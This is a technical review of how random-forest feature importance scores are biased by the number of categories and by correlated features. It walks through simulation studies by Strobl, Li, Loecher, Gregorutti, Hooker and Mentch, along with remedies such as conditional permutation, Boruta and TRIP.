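Researchers test a score for bias using two kinds of simulated data. In the null case, no feature is related to the outcome, so all features should have the same score on average. In a power case, the outcome depends on one feature, which should rank first.

The null case and the power case each catch errors that the other misses. A method that gave every feature a score of zero would pass any null case despite being useless. A method that favoured features with few categories would look excellent in a power case where the relevant feature has only two categories, and only the null case would reveal the preference.

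### Five features with different numbers of categories

Strobl and colleagues ran both tests on random forests. Each of their data sets had 120 observations, a yes-or-no outcome and five features. X1 was continuous, while X2 to X5 had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories, respectively. In the null case, the outcome was a fair coin toss. In the power case, it depended only on X2. At the strongest setting, the chance of a "yes" was 30% in one category of X2 and 70% in the other. They generated 1,000 data sets for each setting.

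In the null case, the standard forest split more often on features with more categories. Impurity importance had an even stronger bias, favouring the continuous feature and those with many categories. Averaged across 1,000 data sets, permutation importance was near zero for all five features, but it varied most between data sets for X5, the 20-category feature. For an analyst with only one data set, X5 is therefore the feature most likely to score far above zero by chance.

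In the power case, impurity importance failed completely. Even at the strongest setting, the average score of X2 was only slightly higher than when X2 was irrelevant. Permutation importance put X2 first in the following shares of the data sets:

| Type of forest | 45% vs 55% | 40% vs 60% | 35% vs 65% | 30% vs 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trees, bootstrap samples | 19% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
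| Unbiased trees, bootstrap samples | 32% | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| Unbiased trees, subsamples | 37% | 73% | 94% | 99% |

The column headings give the chance of a "yes" in the two categories of X2. Picking one of the five features at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the standard forest did no better than guessing when the effect was weakest.

### Lucky splits and repeated cases

Strobl and colleagues trace the bias to two causes. One is that features with more categories have more chances to produce a good split. A standard tree chooses each split by comparing the best cut of each candidate feature, and the more cuts a useless feature allows, the better its best one will look by chance. A feature with k unordered categories can be divided into two groups in 2^(k−1) − 1 ways, which is 1 for two categories, 7 for four, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. A continuous feature with 120 distinct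 values allows 119 cuts. If every cut of a useless feature had an independent 5% chance of looking good, a two-category feature would look good 5% of the time and a four-category feature 30% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷). Cuts of the same feature overlap, so the real gap is smaller.

Impurity importance adds up the gains from these lucky cuts, so it has the same bias. Permutation importance on out-of-bag cases avoids this bias because lucky cuts do not help predict new cases. However, features with many categories appear in more trees and closer to the root, so shuffling one of them changes more predictions, and its score can vary more in either direction.

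The other cause is bootstrap sampling, which draws cases with replacement. Strobl and colleagues isolated its effect by running a χ² test, a standard test of association, between each categorical feature and the outcome in the null case. On the original data, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no association. On bootstrap samples they shifted towards 0, most of all for features with many categories.

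This happens because a bootstrap sample keeps the chance associations of the original data and adds new ones by repeating some cases and omitting others. In large samples, this doubles the average χ² statistic of a useless feature. At the usual 5% threshold, a useless two-category feature then appears associated with the outcome about 17% of the time, and a useless 20-category feature about 72% of the time. Collecting more data does not fix the problem, since the bootstrap sample grows along with the data set. Subsampling without replacement helps because a random part of a data set with no true associations behaves like any smaller data set with none.

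### How well the proposed cure worked

Strobl and colleagues propose a forest that addresses both causes of the bias. Each tree chooses the splitting feature by the p-value of an association test that adjusts for the number of categories, and trains on a random 63.2% of the cases, drawn without replacement. In the null case, this forest selected all five features about equally often, and the spread of the permutation scores no longer grew much with the number of categories. Both changes are needed, because forests that used the association test with bootstrap samples still showed some bias.

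In the power case, the correction nearly doubled the success rate for the weakest effect, from 19% to 37%. An irrelevant feature still ranked first in most data sets, because 120 cases contain little information about so small an effect. With the strongest effect, where the lowest possible error rate is 30%, the correction reduced the forest's error rate from 40.3% to 33.8%, so the preference for irrelevant features was harming the predictions as well as the ranking.

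The benefit was smaller on real data. Strobl and colleagues reanalysed 876 sites in plant RNA to predict whether the cell edits each one. The importances were largely the same as in an earlier analysis that used impurity importance, although the repaired forest separated high scores from low ones more clearly. The error rate fell from 29.0% to 27.9%. This was a mild test, since 41 of the 43 features had four categories each and only two were continuous. Strobl and colleagues say their findings do not apply to data in which all features are continuous or all have the same number of categories.

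### Scoring splits on cases the tree has not seen

Another approach is to keep the standard forest and repair the score. Li and colleagues first prove that deep trees are most at risk. If the null features are independent of each other and of the relevant ones, their total impurity importance has an expected value of at most the order of

d · log(np) / m

where d is the depth of the trees, n the number of cases, p the number of features and m the minimum number of cases in a leaf. Forests usually have deep trees with tiny leaves, so this bound gives little protection in practice.

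Their repair starts from a different formula for impurity importance:

importance of j in one tree = (1/n) Σ fⱼ(xᵢ) · yᵢ

Here fⱼ(xᵢ) is the total change in the node average as case i passes through the splits on feature j. In the four-case tree from the first section, these changes are −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5, and the outcomes are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Multiplying each change by its outcome gives −13.5, −9, 13.5 and 54, and their average is 11.25, the same score as before.

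The average is positive on the training cases even for a null feature, because the tree's cuts were fitted to those same outcomes. Li and colleagues therefore calculate it on each tree's out-of-bag cases, where a null feature's positive and negative products tend to cancel.

The simpler fix of recomputing each split's impurity gain on the out-of-bag cases does not work, because dividing a group in two can never increase its average impurity, so useless splits still score above zero. In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, Loecher (2020) calculates that if a node contains N out-of-bag cases whose outcomes have variance σ², a useless split has an expected gain of σ²/N. This error is therefore largest in the small nodes at the bottom of deep trees.

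Li and colleagues tested the scores on data sets with 1,000 cases and 50 features, where the first feature had two distinct values, the second had three, and so on up to 51. They picked the five relevant features from the first ten, which makes the task as hard as possible for impurity importance. The table gives the AUC for deep trees. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5.

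| Score | Yes-or-no outcome | Numerical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Impurity gain recomputed on out-of-bag cases | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Li and colleagues' out-of-bag score | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Forest of unbiased trees | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Impurity importance ranked the features almost in reverse, with an AUC of 0.12. The out-of-bag score largely corrected this for the yes-or-no outcome. For the numerical outcome, where the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal, it only improved the ranking to random, and the forest of unbiased trees did no better. Removing the bias from a score therefore doesn't ensure that it can find the relevant features. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for the poor results of permutation importance, which is that shuffling a relevant feature hardly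 worsens a model that already predicts badly.

The AUC measures only whether relevant features rank above irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues do not establish whether their score puts the relevant features in a sensible order.

### SHAP inherits the bias from the training cases

Loecher trained a forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID has no bearing on survival, yet both impurity importance and mean absolute SHAP assigned it importance. Permutation importance, calculated on out-of-bag cases, did not. Loecher also reran Strobl and colleagues' null and power cases, and in both, SHAP strongly favoured the continuous feature and the features with many categories.

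Loecher considers this a violation of SHAP's rule that a missing feature must get zero. That seems too harsh, because passenger ID is not missing from a forest whose trees split on it and whose predictions change with it. The SHAP score can therefore correctly describe this forest, and it misleads only those who read it as a statement about survival.

Restricting SHAP to out-of-bag cases is not enough for people who want to learn about the outcome, because errors cannot cancel when absolute values are averaged. To address this, Loecher multiplies each out-of-bag SHAP value by the case's outcome before averaging, much as Li and colleagues do. This removed the credit for passenger ID and separated X2 from the null features much more clearly in the power case. The resulting score measures how far a feature moves the predictions in the right direction, rather than how far it moves them overall.

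Loecher also repeated Li and colleagues' 50-feature test for a yes-or-no outcome. Impurity importance had an AUC of 0.10, ordinary SHAP 0.66 and SHAP on out-of-bag cases 0.73. The highest AUC, 0.92, came from an impurity score that averages the impurity in training and out-of-bag cases, adds a penalty for the difference between them and corrects for the number of cases in the node.

The winning score probably overcorrects. Without the correction for node size, it already averages zero for null features and has an AUC of 0.78. With the correction, the expected gain of a useless split is negative, and features with many values have the most useless splits. All the relevant features in this test have few values, so a score biased against many-valued features has an advantage. Loecher also found that even the scores without a systematic preference fluctuated widely for the 10- and 20-category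 features, so they can still produce false positives in a single data set.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the small leaves that many-valued features tend to create. It calculates how much a SHAP value could change if a few extra cases with unknown outcomes were added to the leaves. Suppose a leaf has five training cases, four of them positive, so it predicts 0.8. With two more cases, the prediction could range from 4/7 to 6/7, or 0.57 to 0.86. A leaf with 80 positives among 100 cases would stay between 0.78 and 0.80. SHAP values are weighted sums of the leaf predictions, so each SHAP value also has a range. The paper's cautious global score takes the smallest absolute value in each range and averages these over the cases.

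With two extra cases, the cautious score reduced the importance of the irrelevant many-category features in the five-feature design. In a 50-feature test with 2,000 cases, its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.82 for ordinary SHAP and 0.85 for an out-of-bag version. The 0.01 difference from ordinary SHAP, over five repetitions, is too small to count as an improvement, and Zhu and colleagues do not claim that their method removes all of the bias. Ordinary SHAP did much better here than in the earlier tests, probably because this test had twice as many cases and larger leaves, which are both simpler changes than using a new score.

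### Changing the model or the data

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, show that a tree is equivalent to a linear regression with one column for each split. A feature's impurity importance, divided by the variance of the outcome, is then the share of that variance explained by the columns for that feature's splits. This share is measured on the training data, so overfitting increases it.

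Their score, MDI+, adds each original feature to that feature's columns and refits the regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It then predicts each case using only one feature's columns, from a regression fitted without that case, and measures how close these predictions are to the true outcomes.

To test for bias, Agarwal and colleagues generated data with five features. Only one of them, which took two values, mattered. The others were continuous or had 4, 10 or 20 categories. They used between 50 and 1,000 cases and repeated each setting 50 times. Plain impurity importance was the only score that failed to identify the relevant feature. MDI+, permutation importance, SHAP and the score from Li and colleagues all identified it. The test is therefore a good argument against plain impurity importance, but it does not show that MDI+ is better than the alternatives. It also does not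 contradict Loecher, because a score can overrate null features and still rank a feature with a strong signal first.

MDI+ describes the refitted regressions, not the original forest. Agarwal and colleagues find that the refitted model usually predicts better, which makes MDI+ more useful for studying the outcome. But someone auditing a forest already in use would get a ranking for a different model.

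*Just add noise* (2026) proposes a newer repair, which adds a little random noise to the features once before training so that tied values become distinct. A two-valued feature then offers as many cutpoints as a continuous one. In experiments on synthetic and real data, this improved the rankings without making the predictions less accurate. The supporting theory doesn't cover the resampling of cases or the random choice of features at each node, both of which are standard in forests. The noise gives null features equal opportunities to be split on but doesn't reduce their scores to zero, so an analyst still needs a way to decide which scores are too low to matter.

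Properties other than the number of categories can also distort a feature's score. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), a review, cites evidence that a feature's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) influences estimates of its relevance, including those from logistic regression and small neural networks. Simulations that vary only the number of categories cannot detect this effect.

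### Testing one's own data

Analysts can build a null case from their own data, which keeps the real features and their peculiarities. One way is to add columns of noise and see which features score higher than the noise. The noise should resemble the real features, because impurity importance would unfairly favor a continuous noise column over a two-category feature. Shuffling a copy of each real feature solves this problem, because the copy has the same values in the same proportions but no relationship with the outcome.

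Boruta, which Kursa and Rudnicki introduced in 2010, is a popular procedure of this kind. *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016) describes the steps. Boruta adds a shuffled copy of every feature, called a shadow, trains a forest on the enlarged table and records a hit for each real feature that scores higher than the best shadow. It repeats this with newly shuffled shadows and tests whether each feature's share of hits differs from one half. It confirms features with significantly more hits, rejects those with significantly fewer, and may leave some undecided. If a feature had a 50% chance of a hit in each round, it would get 16 or more hits in 20 rounds 0.6% of the time. The default significance threshold is 1%, according to *Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods* (2013), and *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests*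 (2023) describes a further correction for testing many features at once.

Boruta does not remove the bias of the score it uses. Every feature has to score higher than the best shadow. With impurity importance, this shadow will often be the copy of a feature with many categories, so a relevant two-category feature may fail the test. *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data* (2021) warns that Boruta inherits the problems of forest importances, including those caused by different numbers of categories. The original version used permutation importance, but *Novel GPU Boruta algorithms for feature selection from high-dimensional data* (2026) points out that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, typically reports impurity importance, so users should check which score their software uses.

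The alternative is to shuffle the outcome and leave the features alone. In 2010, Altmann and colleagues proposed training many forests on shuffled outcomes and recording the importance scores. This gives each feature its own null distribution, which is the range of scores it gets when no feature is related to the outcome. Suppose a 20-category feature scores 12 in the real forest and averages 11 in the shuffled ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5, while a two-category feature scores 5 and averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The raw ranking puts the 20-category feature first, but its score is typical of what it gets by chance, while the two-category feature's score is six standard deviations above its shuffled average.

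This procedure works with any importance score. *Exploratory integration of near-infrared spectroscopy with clinical data*, a study on detecting hepatitis C in blood serum, uses a version of it with impurity importance. The main drawback is that each shuffle requires retraining the model. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 1%, which is too coarse for a table with hundreds of features. Altmann and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve, such as a normal distribution, to the shuffled scores and calculate the p-value from the curve. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* reports that the normal distribution works well in practice.

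Shuffling the outcome makes all features irrelevant at once, which can make the test too strict for weak features. In fully grown trees, impurity importances add up to a fixed total. Strong features account for much of that total in the real forest, but in the shuffled forests it is all spread across irrelevant features. A weakly relevant feature can therefore score lower in the real forest than in the shuffled ones.

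A feature that passes such a test may still add nothing to what the other features provide. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) explains that Boruta relies on a marginal measure of importance, so it does not limit false positives when testing whether a feature helps once the rest are known. A feature can pass easily just because it is correlated with a relevant one. The test also does not rank the features that pass. A weak effect in a large data set can produce a small p-value, so sorting by p-value is not the same as sorting by importance.

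The features that pass are also not necessarily the best for prediction. *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (Oh, 2026) compared 15 selection methods on 26 data sets by training models on the first 5 to 20 features each method chose. Boruta came twelfth in predictive performance. This may be because it is designed to find every relevant feature, including several versions of the same measurement, while a short list predicts best when its features complement each other.

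A feature that fails the test may still be relevant, because a forest's importance scores can only reflect patterns that its trees find. In the earlier example of two coins, where the outcome depends on whether they match, splitting first on either coin gives no real gain. Trees that choose splits greedily may therefore miss the pair if the table contains many other features. Oh found that methods that add one feature at a time also did not reliably find the pair in a simulation of this kind.

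## Simulations with correlated features

Correlation between features can lower or raise permutation importance. Dilution lowers scores when several features carry the same information, because a good model then relies only a little on each. Inflation raises scores when shuffling creates cases unlike any in the training data and the model predicts badly for them. Both can distort a single ranking.

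### Dilution

In *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) found no consensus among earlier simulation studies about how correlation affects importance scores. They therefore derived the permutation importance of the best possible predictor, so that their result excludes any error a training algorithm might add. If this predictor is a sum of functions, one for each feature, a feature's score is twice the variance of its function. For a linear predictor and features with a variance of 1, the score is twice the feature's squared coefficient.

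Suppose that p features and an outcome are jointly normal, each with a variance of 1. Every pair of features has correlation c, and every feature has covariance t with the outcome. The features are interchangeable, so the best predictor gives them all the same coefficient, a. Its errors are uncorrelated with every feature, so a feature must have the same covariance with the prediction as with the outcome:

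a · (1 + (p − 1)c) = t, which gives a = t / (1 − c + pc)

permutation importance of each feature = 2a² = 2 · (t / (1 − c + pc))²

With t = 0.9 and c = 0.9, the formula gives the following scores:

| Number of correlated features | Score of each | Sum of the scores | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 85% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 89% |

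The sum of the features' scores falls as the group grows, even though larger groups predict the outcome slightly better. This is because the coefficient is split among the features, and each feature's score depends on the square of its share. Shuffling all five features together, in the same order, would raise the error by 1.76, more than four times the sum of their separate scores.

Dilution can rank a weaker predictor above stronger ones. Suppose the table with five correlated features also contains an independent feature whose covariance with the outcome is 0.3. Its score is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, more than twice the 0.08 that each correlated feature gets, although any one of those five would predict the outcome far better on its own.

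Gregorutti and colleagues recommend recursive feature elimination for choosing a short list of features. This procedure drops the feature with the lowest score, retrains the model, recalculates the scores and repeats. In the example, it first drops two of the five correlated features. The remaining three then score 0.21 each, which leaves the independent feature with the lowest score, so it is dropped next. The last feature left explains 81% of the variance, whereas the top feature in the original ranking explains 9%.

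The recursive procedure does not always select the better features, however. When selecting two features, it keeps two of the five correlated ones, which explain 85% of the variance. The original ranking would pick the independent feature and one of the five, which together explain 90%. The recursive version did better in Gregorutti and colleagues' simulations, but ranking the features once did better in an earlier comparison by other researchers on a real data set.

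Negative correlation between features raises their scores instead. If two features each have a covariance of 0.4 with the outcome and a correlation of −0.5 with each other, each scores 1.28, compared with 0.32 for one such feature alone.

These numbers all describe the best possible predictor. Gregorutti and colleagues point out that a random forest's scores had been proved to approach these values as the sample grows only under assumptions that include independent features.

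### Inflation

Hooker and Mentch tested fitted models on an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features x1 to x5 had a coefficient of 1, x6 had 0, and x7 to x10 had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The correlation between x1 and x2 was either 0 or 0.9, and the other eight features were independent of all the rest. Because the features had the same spread, their importance ranking in an exact model would follow their coefficients at either correlation.

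They trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on data sets of 2,000 cases, and averaged each feature's rank over repeated simulations. The number of repetitions is 50 in the article's text but 10 in the figure caption.

All three kinds of model ranked the features correctly when there was no correlation, but only the linear models did at a correlation of 0.9. The forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one. Hooker and Mentch conclude that a misleading ranking requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

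They also lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and varied the correlation and the number of cases. The pair should then tie with x8, at an average rank of 4 counting from the least important. With few cases, even a weak correlation pushed the pair above x3, x4 and x5. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. Under strong correlation, the pair's average rank never fell below 5, even with 5,000 cases.

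### How shuffling gives credit to an irrelevant feature

Hooker and Mentch explain the inflation with a smaller example. The outcome is x1 plus noise, x2 has no effect on it, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The training cases lie close to the diagonal on a plot of x1 against x2, with some near (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) but none near (0.1, 0.9).

Shuffling x2 can turn the case (0.1, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.9). Such mismatches are common after shuffling. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, about half of the shuffled cases have a value of x2 more than two standard deviations from the value predicted from x1, compared with about 5% of real cases.

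The correct prediction for (0.1, 0.9) is still 0.1, because x2 is irrelevant. But a tree divides the whole plot into rectangular leaves, each containing some training cases, and predicts the average outcome of the cases in a leaf. The leaf that covers the empty corner around (0.1, 0.9) must therefore extend to the diagonal. The tree predicts about 0.1 there if the leaf extends down to cases near (0.1, 0.1), and about 0.9 if it extends sideways to cases near (0.9, 0.9).

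The outcome depends on the tree's splits. A tree that separates the data mainly by x1 tends to predict correctly in the corner, while one that separates them by x2 tends to predict incorrectly there. Trees often split on x2 because it is a good substitute for x1, especially if the algorithm did not consider x1 at that node. This substitution does little harm for real cases.

The forest averages the two kinds of tree. If 40% of them predict 0.9 and the rest predict 0.1, the forest predicts 0.42 for a case whose expected outcome is 0.1. Shuffling x2 therefore increases the error, so x2 receives a positive importance score even though it has no effect on the outcome.

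This explains the credit given to an irrelevant feature, but in the ten-feature simulation x1 and x2 were both relevant and both scored too high. Hooker and Mentch add that the two features form a strong joint signal, so the forest splits more often on at least one of them. The forest then follows this signal more closely near the edges of the data, where forests usually pull their predictions towards the middle.

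Neural networks also extrapolate poorly, even though they have no leaves. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data from the small example, the networks' predictions differed from one another much more in the empty corners than near the data. This variation also increases the error after shuffling.

### Why the two results are compatible

Gregorutti and colleagues hold each feature's covariance with the outcome fixed. As the correlation between features rises, a smaller coefficient produces the same covariance, so each feature's permutation score falls. Hooker and Mentch hold the coefficients fixed instead. In their data, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 nearly doubles the covariance of x1 with the outcome, because x1 now also carries information about x2, but the permutation score of x1 in an exact model would not change.

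Dilution occurs even with a perfect predictor, whereas the inflation in the ten-feature simulation came entirely from errors that fitted models make away from their training data. In a forest trained on two of Gregorutti and colleagues' correlated features, extrapolation could raise each feature's score above the 0.45 it has under the best predictor, while dilution kept it below the 1.62 of a single feature. A reader could not tell from the score alone how much each effect contributed.

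In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the later version of the article, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) criticise the use of rankings to study an unknown relationship, not their use in model audits. In an audit, the inflated score of x2 correctly describes the forest, whose predictions in the empty corners do depend on x2. That dependence matters if the model may receive such cases after deployment, for example because the population has changed. Otherwise, the score mostly describes behaviour that has no consequences.

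### Conditional permutation and retraining

In 2008, Strobl and colleagues proposed a conditional permutation importance for random forests. Each tree's splits on the other features divide the cases into cells, and the method shuffles a feature only within these cells. The case (0.1, 0.1) would then swap its x2 value mostly with cases that have a low x1, so few shuffled cases would land in the empty corners.

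An analyst must choose which other features define the cells. The original method uses those whose association with the shuffled feature exceeds a threshold. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, treat this threshold as a way to adjust what the score measures. A high threshold leaves few features to condition on, so the score resembles ordinary permutation importance. With a low threshold, the score measures what the feature adds to all the others. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, describe the method as effective for up to about 500 cases but computationally intractable for large data sets.

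Retraining also avoids extrapolation, by testing each new model only on realistic cases. Hooker and Mentch applied conditional permutation and three retraining methods to their ten-feature problem, with 200 cases per data set. Before retraining, they deleted the feature, shuffled it, or replaced it with values drawn to fit the other features. All four methods ranked the features similarly, and all gave x1 and x2 less importance when the two were correlated.

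The agreement is reassuring about extrapolation, but the new ranking still does not match the order of the coefficients. At a correlation of 0.9, only about a fifth of the variance of x1 remains once x2 is known. Its conditional score should therefore match that of an independent feature with a coefficient of about 0.45. This puts x1 and x2 below x7, whose coefficient is 0.5, and above only the useless x6. By their coefficients, x1 and x2 should tie with three other features for third place, but ordinary permutation ranked them near the top.

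These remedies thus replace inflated importance scores with diluted ones. Diluted scores suit someone deciding whether a measurement is worth collecting in addition to the rest, but they are a poor guide to which features the outcome depends on most, because two strong but similar features can both rank near the bottom.

Hooker and colleagues regard conditioning and retraining together as essentially the gold standard, but they warn that retraining can also give surprising results. When the signal is weak, a model may predict better with a shuffled feature than without it, so an improvement does not prove that the original feature was useful.

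### Restricted shuffling and disentangled importance

Borgonovo and colleagues propose a conditional shuffle that works for any model. It converts each feature to a normal scale, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and converts the result to the original scale. Without the conversion, some new cases can still fall outside the range of the data. They prove that, with the conversion, the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the converted features are jointly normal.

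The test reuses Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature problem, but the correlated pair was generated with a Gaussian copula, which makes it a favourable case for the method. The guarantee does not cover features that lie on a ring, such as the sine and cosine of a random angle. The average value of the sine is zero whatever the cosine is, so the sine predicted from the cosine is always zero and the prediction error is the sine itself. The method would then shuffle the sine freely and create points in the empty middle of the ring.

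*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) proposes a different measure, disentangled importance, because scores based on removing or conditioning on features give so little credit to the information features share. The method expresses the correlated features as mixtures of independent hidden variables, scores those variables and divides each score among the features in proportion to the mixture.

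For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the mixtures are:

X1 = 0.85 · Z1 + 0.53 · Z2

X2 = 0.53 · Z1 + 0.85 · Z2

If the best predictor is X1 alone, Z1 accounts for 0.85² = 0.72 of its variance and Z2 for 0.53² = 0.28. The method gives X1 72% of Z1's score and 28% of Z2's, for a total of 0.72 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.60. The other 0.40 goes to X2. The scores add up to the explained variance of 1, including the part that X1 and X2 share. Each of the five correlated features in the dilution example would score 0.18, a fifth of the explained variance.

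Like observational SHAP, this score is unsuitable for an audit because it assigns importance to X2, which the predictor does not use. It suits a scientist who wants to divide the explained variance among related measurements and accepts that a good substitute should get some of the credit.

### A test for extrapolation

Because conditional scores and retraining take time, Foote and Krizanc developed TRIP, a test of whether a forest's ordinary permutation scores are reliable. For any given case, TRIP finds the training cases that fall in the same leaf in each tree and calculates their average distance from that case. A large distance means the forest is basing its prediction on training cases unlike that one.

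Some distance is normal, so TRIP adds a column of independent random numbers to the table before training. It then shuffles each real feature and compares the resulting distances with those from shuffling the random column. If the two sets of distances are equal on average, it should not matter which distance in each pair belongs to the real feature. TRIP therefore randomly swaps the labels within pairs many times and counts how often the difference is as large as the observed one.

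Foote and Krizanc first simulated an outcome that was the sum of eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. In ten data sets of 500 cases, the p-values for the correlated pair were between about 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-value for every independent feature was well above 0.5. TRIP also detected extrapolation when the first two features were the sine and cosine of a random angle, a relationship that a table of correlations would have missed.

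In another simulation, six of the eight features formed two blocks of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each block. Ordinary permutation ranked the two independent features last, whereas conditional permutation ranked them first. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional ranking as correct. But if the outcome was again a plain sum, all eight features had equal coefficients and equal variances, so an exact model would give them equal permutation scores. TRIP correctly flagged the six correlated features, but the claim that the independent ones are the most important depends on defining importance conditionally.

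When one block's correlation was only 0.25, the p-values were spread widely and the permutation scores were only slightly inflated. A high p-value is weak reassurance when there are few test cases. Foote and Krizanc advise against relying on the usual 0.05 threshold because even mild extrapolation may change the order of features with similar scores.

TRIP stops working when there are many features, because distances between cases become too similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases and 10 to 250 features, the p-values of dependent features rose as features were added, whichever distance formula Foote and Krizanc used. They suggest combining the features into a few components before applying TRIP, each a weighted sum of some of the features.

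Foote and Krizanc tried this on gene activity in prostate tissue, to distinguish patients with cancer from healthy ones. They kept the 630 most variable of 12,600 genes and reduced them to seven components. Ordinary and conditional permutation scores were close for components 3 and 6, which had the highest p-values. The scores differed most for components 2, 4 and 7, which had the lowest. This pattern fits the theory, but the test set contained only 34 patients, which they consider too few for strong conclusions. The scores also rank components rather than genes, so a biologist would still have to find out which genes within a component matter.

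### Tabular foundation models

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, November 2026) uses the same importance scores to compare different models. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables. It reads the labelled cases of a new table as context and predicts new cases without adjusting its weights. The study compares two of these models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three versions of boosted trees and an elastic net (a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients).

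Each simulated table had 10 or 50 normally distributed features, of which 60% were irrelevant and independent. The rest included signals, which affected the outcome; redundant partners, whose average with a signal affected the outcome; and proxies, which were correlated with a signal but did not affect the outcome. The correlation between a signal and its partner or proxy was 0, 0.5 or 0.9. There were 200 or 1,000 training cases, and the outcome was linear, threshold, nonlinear or purely interactive. Combining these settings gave 48 scenarios, each repeated 50 times.

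The true importances came from exact formulas for how much of the outcome's variance the best predictor could explain with any given set of features. A feature's marginal importance is the variance it explains alone, its conditional importance is the extra variance it explains when added to all the other features, and its Shapley importance is the extra variance it explains when added, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added.

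When an outcome is linear in a signal with a variance of 1, and a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with that signal, the signal alone explains 1 unit of variance and the proxy alone explains 0.81. Adding the signal to the proxy explains another 0.19, while adding the proxy to the signal explains nothing more. The Shapley importances are (1 + 0.19)/2 = 0.595 for the signal and (0.81 + 0)/2 = 0.405 for the proxy. Disentangled importance gives the same split for this pair.

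Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used a different estimation method for each definition of importance. For marginal importance, they trained a model on one feature at a time. For conditional importance, they used leave-one-feature-out importance. For Shapley importance, they used SAGE, which divides a model's predictive accuracy among its features by the Shapley rule. They tested SAGE only on the datasets with 10 features. The table shows the average rank correlation between the estimated and true importances, excluding irrelevant features. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

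| Model | Marginal, nonlinear outcome | Conditional, linear outcome | Conditional, nonlinear outcome | Conditional, interactive outcome | Shapley, nonlinear outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| XGBoost | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| LightGBM | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| CatBoost | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
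| Elastic net | −0.03 | 0.93 | 0.21 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

The foundation models ranked features at least as well as the boosted trees in most comparisons. Their lead was largest for marginal importance, but part of that lead may be due to the study design. The boosted trees kept the settings chosen for the full table even when trained on a single feature, which encourages overfitting. For the interactive outcome, where every true marginal importance is zero, the absolute values of XGBoost's estimates summed to about 6.5 times the variance of the outcome, compared with 0.07 times for TabPFN-3. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that separate tuning could change the size of the gap.

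They report the effects of correlation and sample size mainly as differences from the average boosted tree. With 200 cases, 50 features and a correlation of 0.5, the foundation models' rank correlations for marginal importance were about 0.2 higher. For Shapley importance, the differences were generally small, especially with 1,000 cases. The boosted trees did better in one difficult scenario, with 1,000 cases, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and an interactive outcome. There, each model's conditional scores were used to identify the features that truly had conditional importance. On average, 75% of the features selected were correct for the boosted trees, 67% for TabPFN-3 and 57% for TabICLv2.

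The elastic net matched the best models when the outcome was linear but failed when the outcome was nonlinear or interactive. An analyst could have detected these failures from its prediction errors. For the interactive outcome, its excess error was about 81% of the outcome's variance, and the signal made up only 80%, so it predicted no better than the mean. However, good predictions do not guarantee a good ranking. The foundation models predicted better than the boosted trees for every kind of outcome but did not always rank the features better.

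The study did not test whether permutation importance, impurity importance or ordinary SHAP would recover these rankings. SAGE also had the advantage of filling in missing values from the true distribution of the features, which analysts do not know in practice.

### From generated data to real data

Because the correct ranking is known in a simulation, the ten-feature example shows that permutation importance can misrank features even when the model predicts well. It cannot show how often rankings fail in practice, because the researcher chose the correlations, the noise and how the outcome depends on the features. Hooker and Mentch used very little noise to make the effect clear.

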